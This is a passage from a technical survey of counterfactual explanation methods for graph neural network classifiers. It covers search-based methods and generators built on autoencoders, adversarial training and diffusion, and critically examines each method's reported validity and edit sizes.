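CF² looks for the mask with the fewest edges among those that meet both conditions. It uses a second mask to do the same for node features. Because the number of ones in a mask has no useful gradient, the method replaces it with the sum of the mask's entries.

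The factual condition makes the edits larger. In the triangle with a tail, deleting edge 1-2 is enough to change the prediction, but that edge alone contains no cycle, so it fails the factual condition. The smallest mask that satisfies both conditions marks all three sides of the triangle, so CF² deletes three edges instead of one. This mask shows more fully what the classifier detected, but it is not the smallest edit that changes the prediction.

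### From fractional edges to real ones

Rounding has no useful gradient, because a small change in a mask entry usually leaves the rounded value the same. A common solution is to compute gradients on a soft graph, whose edges have fractional weights, and to round only at the end. The classifier can assign different labels to the soft graph and the rounded graph.

Suppose a classifier adds up the weights of the three triangle edges and predicts "cycle" if the total is at least 2.5. A soft mask that gives each edge a weight of 0.7 lowers the total to 2.1, which changes the label. Rounding these weights sets all three to 1, which restores the input and its label. If the weights are 0.4 instead, rounding deletes the whole triangle, although deleting one edge would have been enough to change the label.

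COMBINEX computes gradients on soft masks and builds the final graph from rounded ones. Its printed pseudocode, however, checks the label of the soft graph, so a program that followed it literally could report counterfactuals that no longer change the prediction after rounding. CF-GNNExplainer avoids these false reports by querying the classifier on the rounded graph, but it misses some counterfactuals because the soft and rounded masks differ.

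Guo and colleagues describe how RCExplainer reduces the effect of rounding by adding a penalty that pushes mask entries towards 0 or 1 during the search. XPlore instead uses a straight-through estimator, which runs the classifier on the rounded graph and then computes the gradient as if rounding had not changed the numbers. The search therefore always evaluates a real graph, but the gradient is biased, as De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof that the search converges covers only the fractional problem.

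### Edges that are not there

CF-GNNExplainer, CF² and COMBINEX can only delete edges. By the chain rule, the gradient for a mask entry is the gradient for the matching entry of the candidate graph multiplied by the matching entry of A. Where the input graph has no edge, that entry of A is 0, so the mask gradient is also 0, even when the classifier's gradient may show that adding the edge would change the label.

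A search that can only delete edges cannot reach any correct answer for some inputs, such as a tree that would need a cycle. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan that requires an income above 5 and more than three connections. An applicant with an income of 6 and three connections needs one more connection, and deletions move her further from approval. Villia and colleagues point to drug interaction networks, which are incomplete because nobody can test every pair of drugs. If adding a link between a patient's current drug and a proposed one changes the prediction from "safe" to "hypersensitivity", that untested pair is worth investigating.

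Deleting edges cannot add a cycle to a tree, but it can still change a trained classifier's prediction from "tree" to "graph with cycles". De Sanctis and colleagues ran CF-GNNExplainer on trees and on trees with cycles attached, using a classifier with 100% test accuracy. It changed half of the labels, succeeding only on the trees and failing on the graphs with cycles, where deletions can produce a correct answer. They attribute this to the classifier's behaviour on graphs unlike its training data. The results for CF² on the same data suggest a similar pattern. It also changed half of the labels, and its edits averaged 0.491 of the graph with no variation, which is what deleting all 27 edges of a 28-node tree would give.

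C2Explainer, a 2025 method by Jiali Ma, Ichigaku Takigawa and Akihiro Yamamoto, allows edge additions as well as changes to node features. Villia and colleagues note that it draws the additions from a supergraph fixed in advance, which consists of the input graph plus a chosen set of permitted extra edges. This keeps the search small, but the method can find only additions in that set.

XPlore removes the restriction by swapping the two factors. The learned table starts as a copy of A with a little random noise and multiplies a matrix of ones. Every pair of nodes then receives a gradient, so the search can add any edge. A user can raise or lower the starting values of particular pairs to favor some edges.

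XPlore also changes node features, multiplying each by a learned number, which again leaves zeros unchanged. Many molecule datasets store an atom's type as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the column for its element. XPlore can shrink carbon's 1 to 0.4, which corresponds to no atom, but it cannot raise nitrogen's 0. COMBINEX instead adds its changes to the features and keeps them within set limits, so it can raise a zero. It weighs feature changes against edge deletions with a single parameter.

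### What XPlore's own tests show

De Sanctis and colleagues compared XPlore with six other methods on 18 graph datasets. It had the highest validity, alone or tied, on 17. On the molecules of MUTAG, it changed 68% of the labels, compared with 10% for CF-GNNExplainer. On the blood–brain barrier molecules of BBBP, it changed 82%, compared with 22%. XPlore averaged 2 to 15 queries per graph on most datasets.

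In XPlore's ablation on MUTAG, allowing edge additions raised validity from 10% to 46%, and free feature changes raised it to 68%. On the AIDS molecules, edge additions raised validity only from 0.1% to 0.3%, while feature changes raised it to about 30%. Some of XPlore's success on molecules therefore comes from fractional feature values that no real molecule has.

The edits are also large. On BA-Shapes, a set of synthetic graphs with 64 nodes and about 64 edges each, XPlore changed every label, but the average edit was 7.6 times the size of the graph (nodes plus edges), or more than 950 changes. The standard deviation was almost the same as the average, as would happen if half of the graphs changed very little and the other half gained nearly every missing edge. Adding every missing edge to such a graph takes 1,952 additions, about 15 times its size, so the average across both halves would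 be close to the reported one.

De Sanctis and colleagues defend large edits by arguing that the counterfactual graphs stay close to the originals when other models embed both as vectors. That may be a reasonable measure of similarity, but a user cannot learn from a graph with hundreds of new edges which small edit would have changed the prediction. On the synthetic Tree-Grid graphs, which are about the same size, XPlore's edits averaged about a quarter of the graph, so how large the edits are depends on the data.

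### Additions borrowed from attacks

A 2,708-node citation network has more than 3.6 million pairs of nodes, too many for a mask over every pair to be practical. ATEX-CF, which explains only node labels, instead uses a short list of candidate edits. The list contains existing edges near the target node, which can be deleted, and new edges from GOttack, an adversarial method that looks for additions likely to make a classifier mislabel a node.

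Each listed edge has a number between −1 and 1. A number above 0.5 adds the edge, one below −0.5 deletes it, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. The method keeps at most five edits, those with the largest numbers, and trains with a straight-through estimator. Besides the usual two terms, its loss has a third that penalises large relative changes in a node's number of neighbours and in how densely those neighbours are linked. Finally, the method tries undoing the edits one at a time, weakest first, and drops any that aren't needed to keep the new label. This pruning cut the average from 1.71 edits to 1.62.

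Zhang and colleagues use a simplified classifier to explain why adding edges should help. The classifier sums the contributions of a node's neighbours and keeps the node's current label while the total is positive. If every neighbour supports the label and any one alone keeps the total positive, deletions change the label only if they remove every neighbour. But if each suitable new neighbour lowers the total by at least γ, a node with total m needs at most m/γ additions, rounded up, to change its label. With m = 1.2 and γ = 0.5, three are enough. Many real networks average over neighbours instead of summing, so the argument only suggests a tendency.

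The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for a graph convolutional network, a common type of GNN. Each cell shows the share of target nodes whose label changed, then the average number of edits for those nodes.

| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer | CF² | C2Explainer | ATEX-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 49%, 1.70 | 40%, 2.66 | 61%, 1.95 | 72%, 1.63 |
| ogbn-arxiv (citations) | 45%, 1.56 | 42%, 2.85 | 88%, 1.62 | 90%, 1.20 |
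| Chameleon (web pages) | 39%, 1.81 | 21%, 3.51 | 9%, 2.61 | 84%, 1.64 |
| Loan-Decision (synthetic) | 45%, 1.35 | 17%, 3.58 | 0% | 68%, 1.27 |
| BA-Shapes (synthetic) | 64%, 1.33 | 58%, 2.87 | 59%, 3.79 | 83%, 1.24 |
| Tree-Cycles (synthetic) | 49%, 1.95 | 46%, 3.83 | 74%, 3.09 | 58%, 1.29 |

ATEX-CF changed the most labels on every dataset except Tree-Cycles and used the fewest edits on all six. C2Explainer's result of zero on Loan-Decision is suspicious because that dataset comes from the C2Explainer paper, and the settings may not have suited the method. ATEX-CF also ranked first for plausibility on most datasets, but the plausibility score uses the same formula as the third term of ATEX-CF's loss, so the method optimises that score directly.

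Another test on Cora measured how much edge additions help. When every edit used 1 unit of a budget of 20, ATEX-CF changed 70% of the labels. When an addition used 21 units, only deletions were possible, and the share fell to 42%. The source of the candidate additions also mattered: with a limit of five edits, random candidates gave 46% and GOttack's gave 69%. However, an edge chosen because it misleads classifiers may reveal a weakness of the neural network more than a reason for its prediction, and the success rate doesn't distinguish the two.

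Gradients can also be too weak to guide a search. Some GNNs use attention, which gives each neighbour a share of a fixed total. The gradient for an edge then contains the factor a(1 − a), where a is that neighbour's share. With 100 similar neighbours, both a and the factor are about 0.01. The sigmoid applied to the mask has a slope of at most 0.25, which shrinks the gradient further. Zhang and colleagues attribute CF-GNNExplainer's failure to produce results on two attention-based networks trained on the loan data to these weak gradients. ATEX-CF, whose mask passes through neither the attention function nor a sigmoid, changed 47% and 44% of the labels on those networks.

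## Generators built on autoencoders and adversarial training

A search reuses nothing from one graph when it moves to the next. If the same bond decides most of the predictions for 10,000 molecules, the two-phase search and CF-GNNExplainer each have to find that bond again for each molecule.

Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo (2023), in *Robust Stochastic Graph Generator for Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that a search needs someone to choose its edit rule, which for molecules requires knowledge of valence and chemical bonds. A generator instead learns from the training graphs which changes turn one class into the other.

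Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CLEAR*, emphasise generating counterfactuals for unseen graphs. Because their trained generator needs no new optimisation for each input, it took about 0.01 seconds per counterfactual graph on synthetic data, compared with 25 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer. Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo (2025), in *Are Generative-Based Graph Counterfactual Explainers Worth It?*, add that a user can sample one trained model repeatedly to get several counterfactuals for the same input. The triangle with a tail, for example, has three equally small counterfactuals. Having several can be useful because a chemist who cannot make one suggested molecule may be able to make another.

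### CLEAR: rebuilding the graph with another label

CLEAR adapts the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. An ordinary autoencoder tries to reproduce its input. CLEAR tries to produce a similar graph to which the classifier gives a chosen target label. It works in four steps:

1. The encoder takes the graph and the target label and outputs the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution, from which the method draws a vector Z.
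2. The decoder turns Z and the target label into new node features and a table of edge probabilities, one for every pair of nodes.
3. The method draws each edge at random with its probability, which gives an ordinary graph.
4. A matching step works out which node of the new graph corresponds to which node of the input.

Drawing Z again gives another counterfactual graph. Training minimises the loss

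L = d(G, G′) + α · l(f(G′), Y*) + KL

Here d is the distance between the input G and the new graph G′ in edges and node features, and l is large when the classifier f does not give G′ the target label Y*. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a reference distribution that depends on the target label. Keeping it small helps random draws of Z decode into sensible graphs. Training uses the classifier's predictions in place of known correct counterfactuals. Ordinary backpropagation through l needs the classifier's gradients during training, although Ma and colleagues describe the classifier as a black box.

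The matching step is necessary because the encoder averages all the node vectors into one, which discards the numbering of the nodes. Suppose the decoder correctly turns the triangle with a tail into a six-node path, but with the edges 3-1, 1-5, 5-2, 2-6 and 6-4. Comparing this path with the input entry by entry gives nine edits, but with the right renumbering there is only one. Six nodes can be numbered in 720 ways and 25 nodes in about 10^25, and finding the best numbering is NP-hard in general. *CLEAR* uses a learned matching, and its implementation also limits the number of nodes per graph for each dataset. The limit for molecules was 30, and the experiments left out larger ones.

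Sampling each node pair separately also tends to produce graphs that are too dense, because sparse graphs have many absent edges. If a decoder gives each absent edge a probability of 5%, a molecule with 25 atoms and 25 bonds gains about 14 bonds, and a brain network with 116 regions and 656 edges gains about 300 edges.

Ma and colleagues compared CLEAR with other methods on 20 test graphs from each of three datasets, generating three counterfactual graphs per input. Between 94% and 98% of CLEAR's graphs had the target label, but the edits were large. On synthetic graphs with 20 nodes and about 45 edges, 77% of the adjacency matrix stayed the same, which matched the result for random editing. About 44 of the 190 node pairs therefore changed, roughly as many as the graph had edges.

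CLEAR's advantage on molecules owes much to the set-up. The authors simulated the labels from an artificial node feature, which adding or removing edges does not affect. The rival methods edited only the structure, and none got above 54% validity, while CLEAR can change features and reached 98%. (The printed formula would make each label almost a coin toss, which no classifier could predict with the reported accuracy of 90%. The experiments probably used a steeper rule.)

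### An extra variable for causal structure

Some properties of a graph depend on others. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a model rejects a research team's grant application. The counterfactual graph has more collaborations, but more collaboration would also change the team's culture. Adding the links without changing the culture would produce a graph of a team that could not exist.

Causal links are hard to learn from data because different causal models can produce the same data. CLEAR therefore also gives its encoder an observed auxiliary variable S for each graph, which narrows down the hidden factors behind that graph.

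In the synthetic dataset, for example, each graph has two communities of ten nodes. The density of the second is a hidden factor minus 0.15 times the density of the first, so a denser first community makes the second slightly sparser. Across all graphs the hidden factor varies by 0.85, which hides an effect of at most 0.15. S is a digit from 0 to 9 that marks which tenth of this range the factor falls in. Among graphs with the same S, the factor varies by only 0.085, so the effect becomes visible.

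In the test, 65% of CLEAR's counterfactual graphs moved the second community in the right direction, compared with 52% for random edits and 14% or less for the other methods. On the other two datasets CLEAR scored 64% and 73%, and no other method scored above 53%. About a third of CLEAR's outputs still break the causal rule, and CLEAR's developers built S into the data themselves. Villia and colleagues object that CLEAR relies on an underlying causal model, which real datasets often lack. CLEAR does not need the model itself, but it does need an S that carries information about the hidden factors.

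The causal edits also conflict with minimality. In the synthetic data, the label depends only on the first community, so changing the prediction does not require edits to the second. Those edits make the counterfactual graph more realistic, but they lengthen the explanation with changes that may not affect the classifier's output.

### The adjacency matrix as an image

Adversarial training replaces the reconstruction objective with a competition between two networks. A discriminator learns to distinguish real graphs from generated ones, while a generator learns to produce graphs that the discriminator classifies as real.

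G-CounteRGAN, an earlier method by Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo, adapts an adversarial explainer that was not designed for graphs. It treats the adjacency matrix as a black-and-white image and processes it with convolutions, small filters that combine neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels in an image show neighbouring parts of a scene, but which pixels are neighbours in an adjacency matrix depends on how the nodes are numbered. For example, the triangle edges 1-2, 1-3 and 2-3 occupy three touching pixels. Renumbering the triangle's nodes as 1, 4 and 6 leaves the graph unchanged, but none of the three pixels touch any more. This problem affects brain networks less because their regions have fixed numbers, but adjacent rows still need not describe regions with similar roles.

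### RSGG-CE: a generator that proposes changes

RSGG-CE (Prado-Romero et al., 2023) replaces the image filters with a graph network. The encoder computes one vector for each node. For each pair of nodes, the decoder takes the dot product of their vectors and squashes it to between −1 and 1. The result is a residual, which is added to the pair's entry in the input adjacency matrix. A residual of −0.8 lowers the entry of an existing edge from 1 to 0.2, and a residual of 0.1 raises the entry of an absent edge from 0 to 0.1. The method later treats these sums as edge probabilities. Each node keeps its own vector, so row 3 of the output still describes node 3, and the output nodes don't need to be matched to the input nodes.

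The generator that explains "cycle" predictions trains only on graphs that the classifier labels "cycle". The discriminator's real examples are the graphs that the classifier labels "no cycle". The generator therefore learns to turn graphs with cycles into graphs that look like real trees. Explaining "no cycle" predictions requires another generator, trained with the two sets of graphs swapped.

RSGG-CE uses the classifier in two ways during training. The classifier's labels sort the training graphs into the two groups and filter the generator's output, so a generated graph enters the discriminator's training only if the classifier gives it a new label. Prado-Romero and colleagues include the filter because a generator might otherwise learn null residuals, which leave the input unchanged. The risk is greatest when the classes look alike. For example, an unchanged scan from the autism class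 may already pass for a typical one, so training against the discriminator does little to make the generator edit it. Because RSGG-CE uses only the classifier's labels, it doesn't need the classifier's gradients.

For a new input, the method starts with an empty graph and fills it in a fixed order:

1. For each edge of the input, it decides at random whether to keep the edge, using the edge's probability.
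2. It goes through the absent pairs one at a time, decides at random whether to add each edge, and queries the classifier after each decision.
3. It returns the first graph with a new label, or the unchanged input if it runs out of pairs.

The order favours small edits because a sparse graph has far fewer existing edges than absent ones. It also lets the method stop before considering most of the possible edge additions, whereas CLEAR samples every node pair before it has a graph.

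As an invented example, suppose that for the triangle with a tail, the trained generator assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of edges 1-2 and 2-3, 0.2 to edge 1-3, 0.95 to each tail edge, and 0.02 to each absent pair. The table shows three possible runs, none of which happens to add an edge.

| Run | Existing edges dropped | Absent pairs tried | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1-3 | 1-4 | 1 | No cycle, one edit |
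| B | 1-3, 4-5 | 1-4 | 1 | No cycle, two edits |
| C | None | All nine | 9 | Input returned unchanged |

Run A is the ideal case. Run B includes an unneeded edit, and unlike the two-phase search, the method never tries to undo edits. With these probabilities, 14% of runs drop at least one tail edge. Run C has already failed when the first step ends, because adding edges cannot break a cycle. The triangle survives the first step in 16% of runs, and in those cases the user would have to run the method again.

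The procedure works better on trees. If all of a tree's edges survive the first step, the first added edge creates a cycle, the classifier detects it on the next query, and the method returns a single edit. In both directions, RSGG-CE still needs the classifier after training. The paper calls it "zero-shot" because it needs no retraining for a new graph.

### How RSGG-CE performed

Prado-Romero and colleagues tested five methods on Tree-Cycles, a set of 500 synthetic graphs with 28 nodes each, and on the 101 autism scans that Abrate and Bonchi used. The table gives validity, the average number of edits and the average number of queries. MEG, which uses reinforcement learning, has to be trained from scratch for each input and did not converge on the scans. The researchers recorded no queries for MEG or CF².

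| Method | Tree-Cycles: validity | Edits | Queries | Autism: validity | Edits | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | 0.530 | 160 | – | – | – | – |
| CF² | 0.496 | 28 | – | 0.463 | 656 | – |
| CLEAR | 0.504 | 62 | 4,342 | 0.554 | 1,479 | 5,339 |
| G-CounteRGAN | 0.504 | 182 | 1,321 | 0.529 | 3,184 | 1,183 |
| RSGG-CE | 0.885 | 11 | 122 | 0.603 | 235 | 795 |

On Tree-Cycles, RSGG-CE is clearly the best of the five. Judging by their scores, the others seem to have hardly responded to their input. Trees make up 50.4% of the dataset and graphs with cycles 49.6%. CLEAR and G-CounteRGAN both score exactly 0.504, as they would if they added so many edges that every output contained a cycle. CF² scores 0.496 and seems to delete every edge, as it did in XPlore's tests. The paper's pictures of the outputs fit this reading, showing that CLEAR adds too many edges and G-CounteRGAN produces densely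 connected graphs.

RSGG-CE's edits are still far from minimal. The Tree-Cycles graphs are connected, with 28 nodes and an average of 27.57 edges. A 28-node tree has 27 edges, so the graphs with cycles need only about 1.1 removals on average to become trees, and each tree needs one addition to gain a cycle. The best possible average is therefore about 1.1 edits, compared with RSGG-CE's 11. Every method's settings were also tuned on Tree-Cycles, and RSGG-CE gained the most from the tuning.

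The autism result is weaker. The gap between 0.603 and CLEAR's 0.554 amounts to about five scans, and 235 edits affect more than a third of a typical network's edges. (The query count doesn't fit the printed algorithm either. A failed run on a scan would use about 6,000 queries, one for each absent pair, so failures on 40% of the scans would push the average to at least 2,400. The code probably queries less often.)

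The comparison covers only learning-based methods and omits search baselines such as the two-phase search. In a survey that the same three researchers co-wrote, that search changed the label of every autism scan with about ten edits. The comparison therefore shows that RSGG-CE is a better generator than CLEAR and G-CounteRGAN, but not whether a generator was the right choice for 101 scans.

On Tree-Cycles graphs with 128 nodes and four cycles each, validity rose to 100% as the cycles grew from 3 to 28 nodes, because the sampling step is more likely to break a longer cycle. If the method drops each cycle edge with probability 0.2, a triangle stays intact 51% of the time and a seven-node cycle 21%. When the number of three-node cycles increased from 2 to 32, the number of edits grew in proportion and validity fell only slightly. Increasing the graph size to as many as 512 nodes did not lower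 validity.

### GIST: starting from the other side

In *Graph Inverse Style Transfer for Counterfactual Explainability*, Prenkaj, Zaradoukas and Kasneci (2025) present GIST, which searches the dataset in random order until it finds a graph with a different predicted label, then moves back from that graph towards the input. They argue that methods which push the input towards the decision boundary can overshoot it and destroy useful structure on the way.

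The step back uses a neural network that computes a vector for each node of the starting graph and an edge probability for each pair of nodes. Its loss is

L = α · L_content + (1 − α) · L_style

The method takes its name from style transfer, which redraws the content of one picture in the style of another. Its content term measures how much the new graph differs from the starting graph in edges and node features. Its style term compares the new graph with the input through the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian. This matrix is built from a graph's edges and each node's number of neighbours, and its eigenvalues summarise how the graph is connected.

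The paper sets α to 0.9, so nine-tenths of the weight in the loss favours staying close to a randomly chosen graph. Suppose the input is the triangle with a tail, and the random graph is a star in which node 1 is connected to all the others. The star is seven edits from the input if the nodes keep their numbers, and most of the loss penalises changing the star. On the AIDS molecules, raising α from 0.1 to 0.9 increased both validity and the distance from the input.

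The style term cannot fully make up for this, because eigenvalues do not record which nodes an edge joins. A brain network and a copy with its regions shuffled have the same eigenvalues, although a neurologist would consider them completely different. Prenkaj and colleagues regard spectral difference as more principled than edit distance. It may suit questions about overall shape, but it is less suited to a user who asked for a list of edits.

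Their theoretical guarantees are also weaker than stated. The spectral gap measures how well connected a graph is. They claim that the gap of a weighted average of two graphs' Laplacians always lies between the gaps of the two graphs, but the upper bound can fail. The paths 1-2-3-4 and 3-1-4-2 each have a gap of about 0.59. Together they contain every possible edge exactly once, so their equal average is a complete graph with half-weight edges, and its gap is 2. The lower bound does hold, and averaging two connected graphs does give a connected one. But these results concern a graph with fractional edges, and a graph sampled from it may not share its properties.

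Prenkaj and colleagues tested the three generators on the same datasets. Each cell shows validity, then the average edit distance.

| Dataset (average nodes, edges) | CLEAR | RSGG-CE | GIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS, molecules (16, 16) | 4%, 215 | 13%, 35 | 94%, 52 |
| BBBP, molecules (24, 26) | 27%, 1,430 | 40%, 23 | 96%, 42 |
| PROTEINS (39, 73) | 56%, 6,020 | 24%, 44 | 79%, 111 |
| BA-Shapes, synthetic (57, 82) | 91%, 958 | 100%, 89 | 100%, 111 |

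GIST changes labels far more reliably on real data, but its edits often replace the input instead of adjusting it. The average molecule in the AIDS dataset has 32 atoms and bonds combined, and GIST makes 52 edits. On BBBP it averages 42 edits, while looking up the nearest real molecule with another label took 28 in the earlier survey. The GIST paper suggests starting from a graph that resembles the input, which might considerably reduce the number of edits.

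High validity also doesn't guarantee that GIST will change the label of an individual graph, because its loss has no term for the classifier, which only helps choose the starting graph. The paper states that the step back always preserves a changed label, but its own figure of 79% on PROTEINS contradicts this. When there are more than two labels, GIST doesn't control which new label results, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

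CLEAR's distances are the strangest in the table. A 24-atom molecule has only 276 pairs of atoms, so a distance of 1,430 edits is hard to explain unless the output contains many extra nodes. A decoder with a fixed maximum size could produce these nodes if no later step removed them.

### Repeated, empty and outdated answers

A generator can supply several counterfactuals only if its samples differ in useful ways. An adversarial generator may suffer from mode collapse, in which it produces the same output for every input because that output passes the discriminator. Autoencoders have a similar problem, posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores Z, so resampling Z doesn't change the output. *GCFX* (2026) attributes the low diversity of ordinary graph autoencoders to posterior collapse. Its model replaces each node's vector with the nearest entry from a learned codebook of local patterns,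 then samples the edges repeatedly to produce several candidates.

Sampled graphs can differ without offering different explanations. Runs A and B of the RSGG-CE example return different graphs, but both break the cycle at edge 1-3, and B adds only an irrelevant deletion. Drawing several samples could plausibly yield different explanations, but the papers give little evidence that it does. Prado-Romero and colleagues infer from steady training losses that RSGG-CE avoids mode collapse, but losses do not measure how much the outputs vary. Ma and colleagues drew three graphs per input and reported how many were valid, leaving diversity to future work.

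Generators can also return the input graph unchanged. CLEAR's loss, like CF-GNNExplainer's, can be lower for the unchanged input than for a graph with a changed label, though in CLEAR a large enough α reverses this. RSGG-CE returns the input by design when sampling fails. An evaluation program that ignores validity would record this as an edit distance of zero, the best possible score.

A generator also depends on its training graphs. RSGG-CE's validity on Tree-Cycles levelled off only above about 250 training graphs, more than twice the size of the whole autism dataset. CLEAR was trained on 6,000 synthetic graphs. GIST needs the dataset even after training, because each explanation starts from a graph in the dataset.

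The learned edit rule is also specific to one classifier. If a hospital retrains its classifier on new scans, CLEAR's decoder still targets the old decision boundary, and RSGG-CE's generator still reflects the old division of the training graphs. RSGG-CE's queries would at least expose the failures, because they go to the new classifier. Changes in the data cause similar problems. *Adapting to Change* (2023) combines a generative explainer with a drift detector, which signals when counterfactuals have become invalid and triggers an update. *Unifying Evolution, Explanation, and Discernment* (Prenkaj, Villaizán-Vallelado and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to changing graphs with GRACIE, a generative model that classifies and explains the graphs and updates itself over time. A search that only queries the classifier needs no drift detector or updates, because its next query goes to the new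 model.

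## Generators built on diffusion models

CLEAR generates all the edges of its output in a single pass and often produces far too many. A diffusion model instead builds a graph through many small corrections. Training corrupts real graphs at random and teaches a neural network to repair them. To generate a new graph, the network starts from a heavily corrupted one and repairs it step by step.

### Adding noise and removing it

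Diffusion models for images add a small random number to every pixel at each step. On an adjacency matrix, this produces fractional edges between all pairs of nodes. *Diffusion Models for Graphs Benefit from Discrete State Spaces* replaces this continuous noise with discrete noise, which switches whole edges on or off, so every intermediate version is still a graph. Across four datasets, this cut the average discrepancy between the statistics of generated and real graphs by a factor of 1.5.

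In the simplest scheme, each pair of nodes has probability β of changing at each step, gaining an edge if it had none and losing it otherwise. After two steps with β = 0.1, a pair differs from the original with probability 0.18 rather than 0.2, because two changes cancel out. As the number of steps grows, this probability approaches one half, where the graph retains no information about the input.

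DiGress, a diffusion model that also handles atom and bond types, adds noise differently, and *Classifier-free graph diffusion for molecular property targeting* (Ninniri, Podda and Bacciu, 2023) uses the same method. Each atom or bond either keeps its type or gets a new one, drawn in proportion to how common each type is in the training data. "No bond" counts as a type, so noisy graphs stay sparse. A molecule with 25 atoms and 25 bonds has 300 pairs of atoms. Noise that treats "edge" and "no edge" alike would leave it with about 150 bonds, while DiGress noise would leave it with about 25.

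To remove noise, the network takes the whole noisy graph as input and predicts the original type of every atom and every pair of atoms. The method samples a slightly less noisy graph from these predictions, feeds it back to the network, and repeats until no noise is left.

Repeated denoising is the main reason to expect plausible outputs from a diffusion model. Suppose an atom has room for one more bond, which could go to either of two neighbours. A model that samples both bonds independently in one pass, each with probability 0.5, adds both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. A diffusion model can add one bond in an early step, and in later steps the network takes that bond as input and lowers the probability of the other. But the network learns valence only from examples, and no rule stops it from adding a forbidden bond.

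Ninniri and colleagues also point out that the number of nodes cannot change during denoising. A counterfactual method built this way can replace an atom or cut its bonds, but it cannot add a new atom. *Graph Diffusion that can Insert and Delete* (2025) addresses this limit, but the explainers below do not use its approach.

### D4Explainer: a counterfactual term in the training loss

In *D4Explainer*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) address a weakness of searches that only delete edges, which can change a prediction from "tree" to "cycle" without creating a cycle, as XPlore's tests also showed. They use a diffusion model that can both add and remove edges and that learns what ordinary graphs look like.

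Each training step takes a graph, flips every pair of nodes with some probability between 0 and 0.5, and gives the noisy graph to the network together with the original node features and the noise level. The network returns a probability for every edge. The method samples a graph from these probabilities and runs the classifier on it. The loss is

L = L_dist + α · L_cf

L_dist measures how badly the network's probabilities reconstruct the input's edges. L_cf is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the original label, so it falls from 2.3 when p is 0.9 to 0.11 when p is 0.1. Together, the two terms should train the network to restore every edge except those that the original label depends on. As with CLEAR, an unchanged graph can still have the lowest loss if α is small, and Chen and colleagues set α between 0.001 and 0.1.

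(The printed L_dist also weights each noise level by 1 − 2β̄ + 1/T, where β̄ is the flip probability and T the number of levels. The paper describes this as an emphasis on the harder, noisier cases. The weight actually falls from about 1 to 1/T as the noise rises.)

To explain a new graph, D4Explainer adds noise to it, runs the network once, and samples each edge independently from the resulting probabilities. It skips the repeated denoising that is the main reason to expect plausible graphs from a diffusion model, so it works more like a denoising autoencoder. The noise can also be heavy. At a flip probability of 0.25, the middle of the training range, a molecule with 25 atoms and 25 bonds loses about 6 bonds and gains about 69 false ones, and the network has to correct these errors in one pass.

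Chen and colleagues do use repeated denoising for another task, generating a typical graph for a whole class. At every step they sample several candidates, keep the one the classifier assigns to the class most confidently, and add slightly less noise to it than before. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 50 raised the classifier's average confidence from 0.52 to 0.81 for mutagenic molecules, but it stayed at 0.99 for graphs with cycles. Repetition therefore seems to matter more for molecules, whose structure is more complicated.

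The evidence that D4Explainer's counterfactual graphs look like real ones comes from comparing the number of neighbours per node, the density of triangles, and the eigenvalue spectrum. On BBBP the combined discrepancy was 0.086, against 0.126 for CF-GNNExplainer. On Mutag it was 0.142, and a method that only ranks edges by importance did slightly better, at 0.138. None of these statistics involves atom types, so a molecule can match them and still break valence rules. D4Explainer also doesn't represent bond types, so it can add an edge between two atoms without specifying whether the bond is single or double.

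In Chen and colleagues' tests, D4Explainer changed the predicted label more often than competing methods on seven of eight datasets. However, Bechtoldt and Bender found that the method checked labels on graphs with fractional edges, the rounding problem that also affects COMBINEX. In their own comparison, they rounded the edges before counting successes.

### Steering toward a label

D4Explainer trains its network to move a graph's prediction away from the original label, without using a target label. Changing how strongly the network does this requires retraining it with a different α. Other diffusion models accept a target at generation time. In DiGress, a second network predicts a molecule's properties from a noisy graph, and its gradients push each denoising step toward the target.

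Ninniri and colleagues object that most noisy graphs are not molecules and have no chemical properties to predict. Their own model, FreeGress, drops the second network and gives the target to the denoiser as an extra input. During training, a placeholder sometimes replaces the target, partly because a network that always receives it may learn to ignore it. The same network can then predict with or without a target. For each atom and pair, the guided probability is

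p(no target) + s · (p(target) − p(no target))

The guidance scale s amplifies the difference that the target makes. If the network gives nitrogen a probability of 0.3 without the target and 0.5 with it, s = 3 raises the probability to 0.9. FreeGress reduced the error in matching requested properties by up to 88% compared with DiGress.

FreeGress generates molecules from scratch. In *Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation*, Bechtoldt and Bender (2025) use the same kind of model to edit an existing graph. Their method, GDCE, adds noise to the input for only τ steps, so some of its details survive, and then denoises it with the new target. A larger τ gives the model more freedom to reach the target but lets the output differ more from the input.

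One test used planar graphs (graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges) with eight nodes. The model had to produce a connected planar graph with one edge fewer than the input, so the smallest possible distance was one edit. At τ = 50, 91% of the outputs were connected and planar. All of these had the right number of edges, and they averaged 1.57 edits from the input. FreeGress, which generates graphs from scratch, averaged 4.13 edits.

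The goal in the second test was to start from drug-like molecules whose logP was outside a desirable range and find similar molecules inside it. LogP measures how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water. Similarity runs from 0 to 1. The "both" column is the product of the two shares before it.

| Method | Chemically acceptable | Of these, logP in range | Both | Similarity to input |
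|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDCE, τ = 10 | 59% | 32% | 19% | 0.50 |
| GDCE, τ = 50 | 40% | 41% | 16% | 0.44 |
| GDCE, τ = 100 | 16% | 50% | 8% | 0.28 |
| FreeGress | 71% | 55% | 39% | 0.04 |

At best, fewer than one output in five was an acceptable molecule with the requested property. Adding more noise made the molecules worse, which is odd because 71% of the molecules the model produces from pure noise are acceptable. The cause may be that the model was trained on partly noisy molecules paired with their own labels, whereas GDCE pairs a partly noisy molecule from one class with the label of the other.

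Neither test uses GDCE to explain a classifier. Edge counts and logP are properties that a program can compute, so the results show that GDCE can edit a graph toward a property, but not that it can identify what a trained network responds to.

### GDCE-I: recording the noise and replaying it

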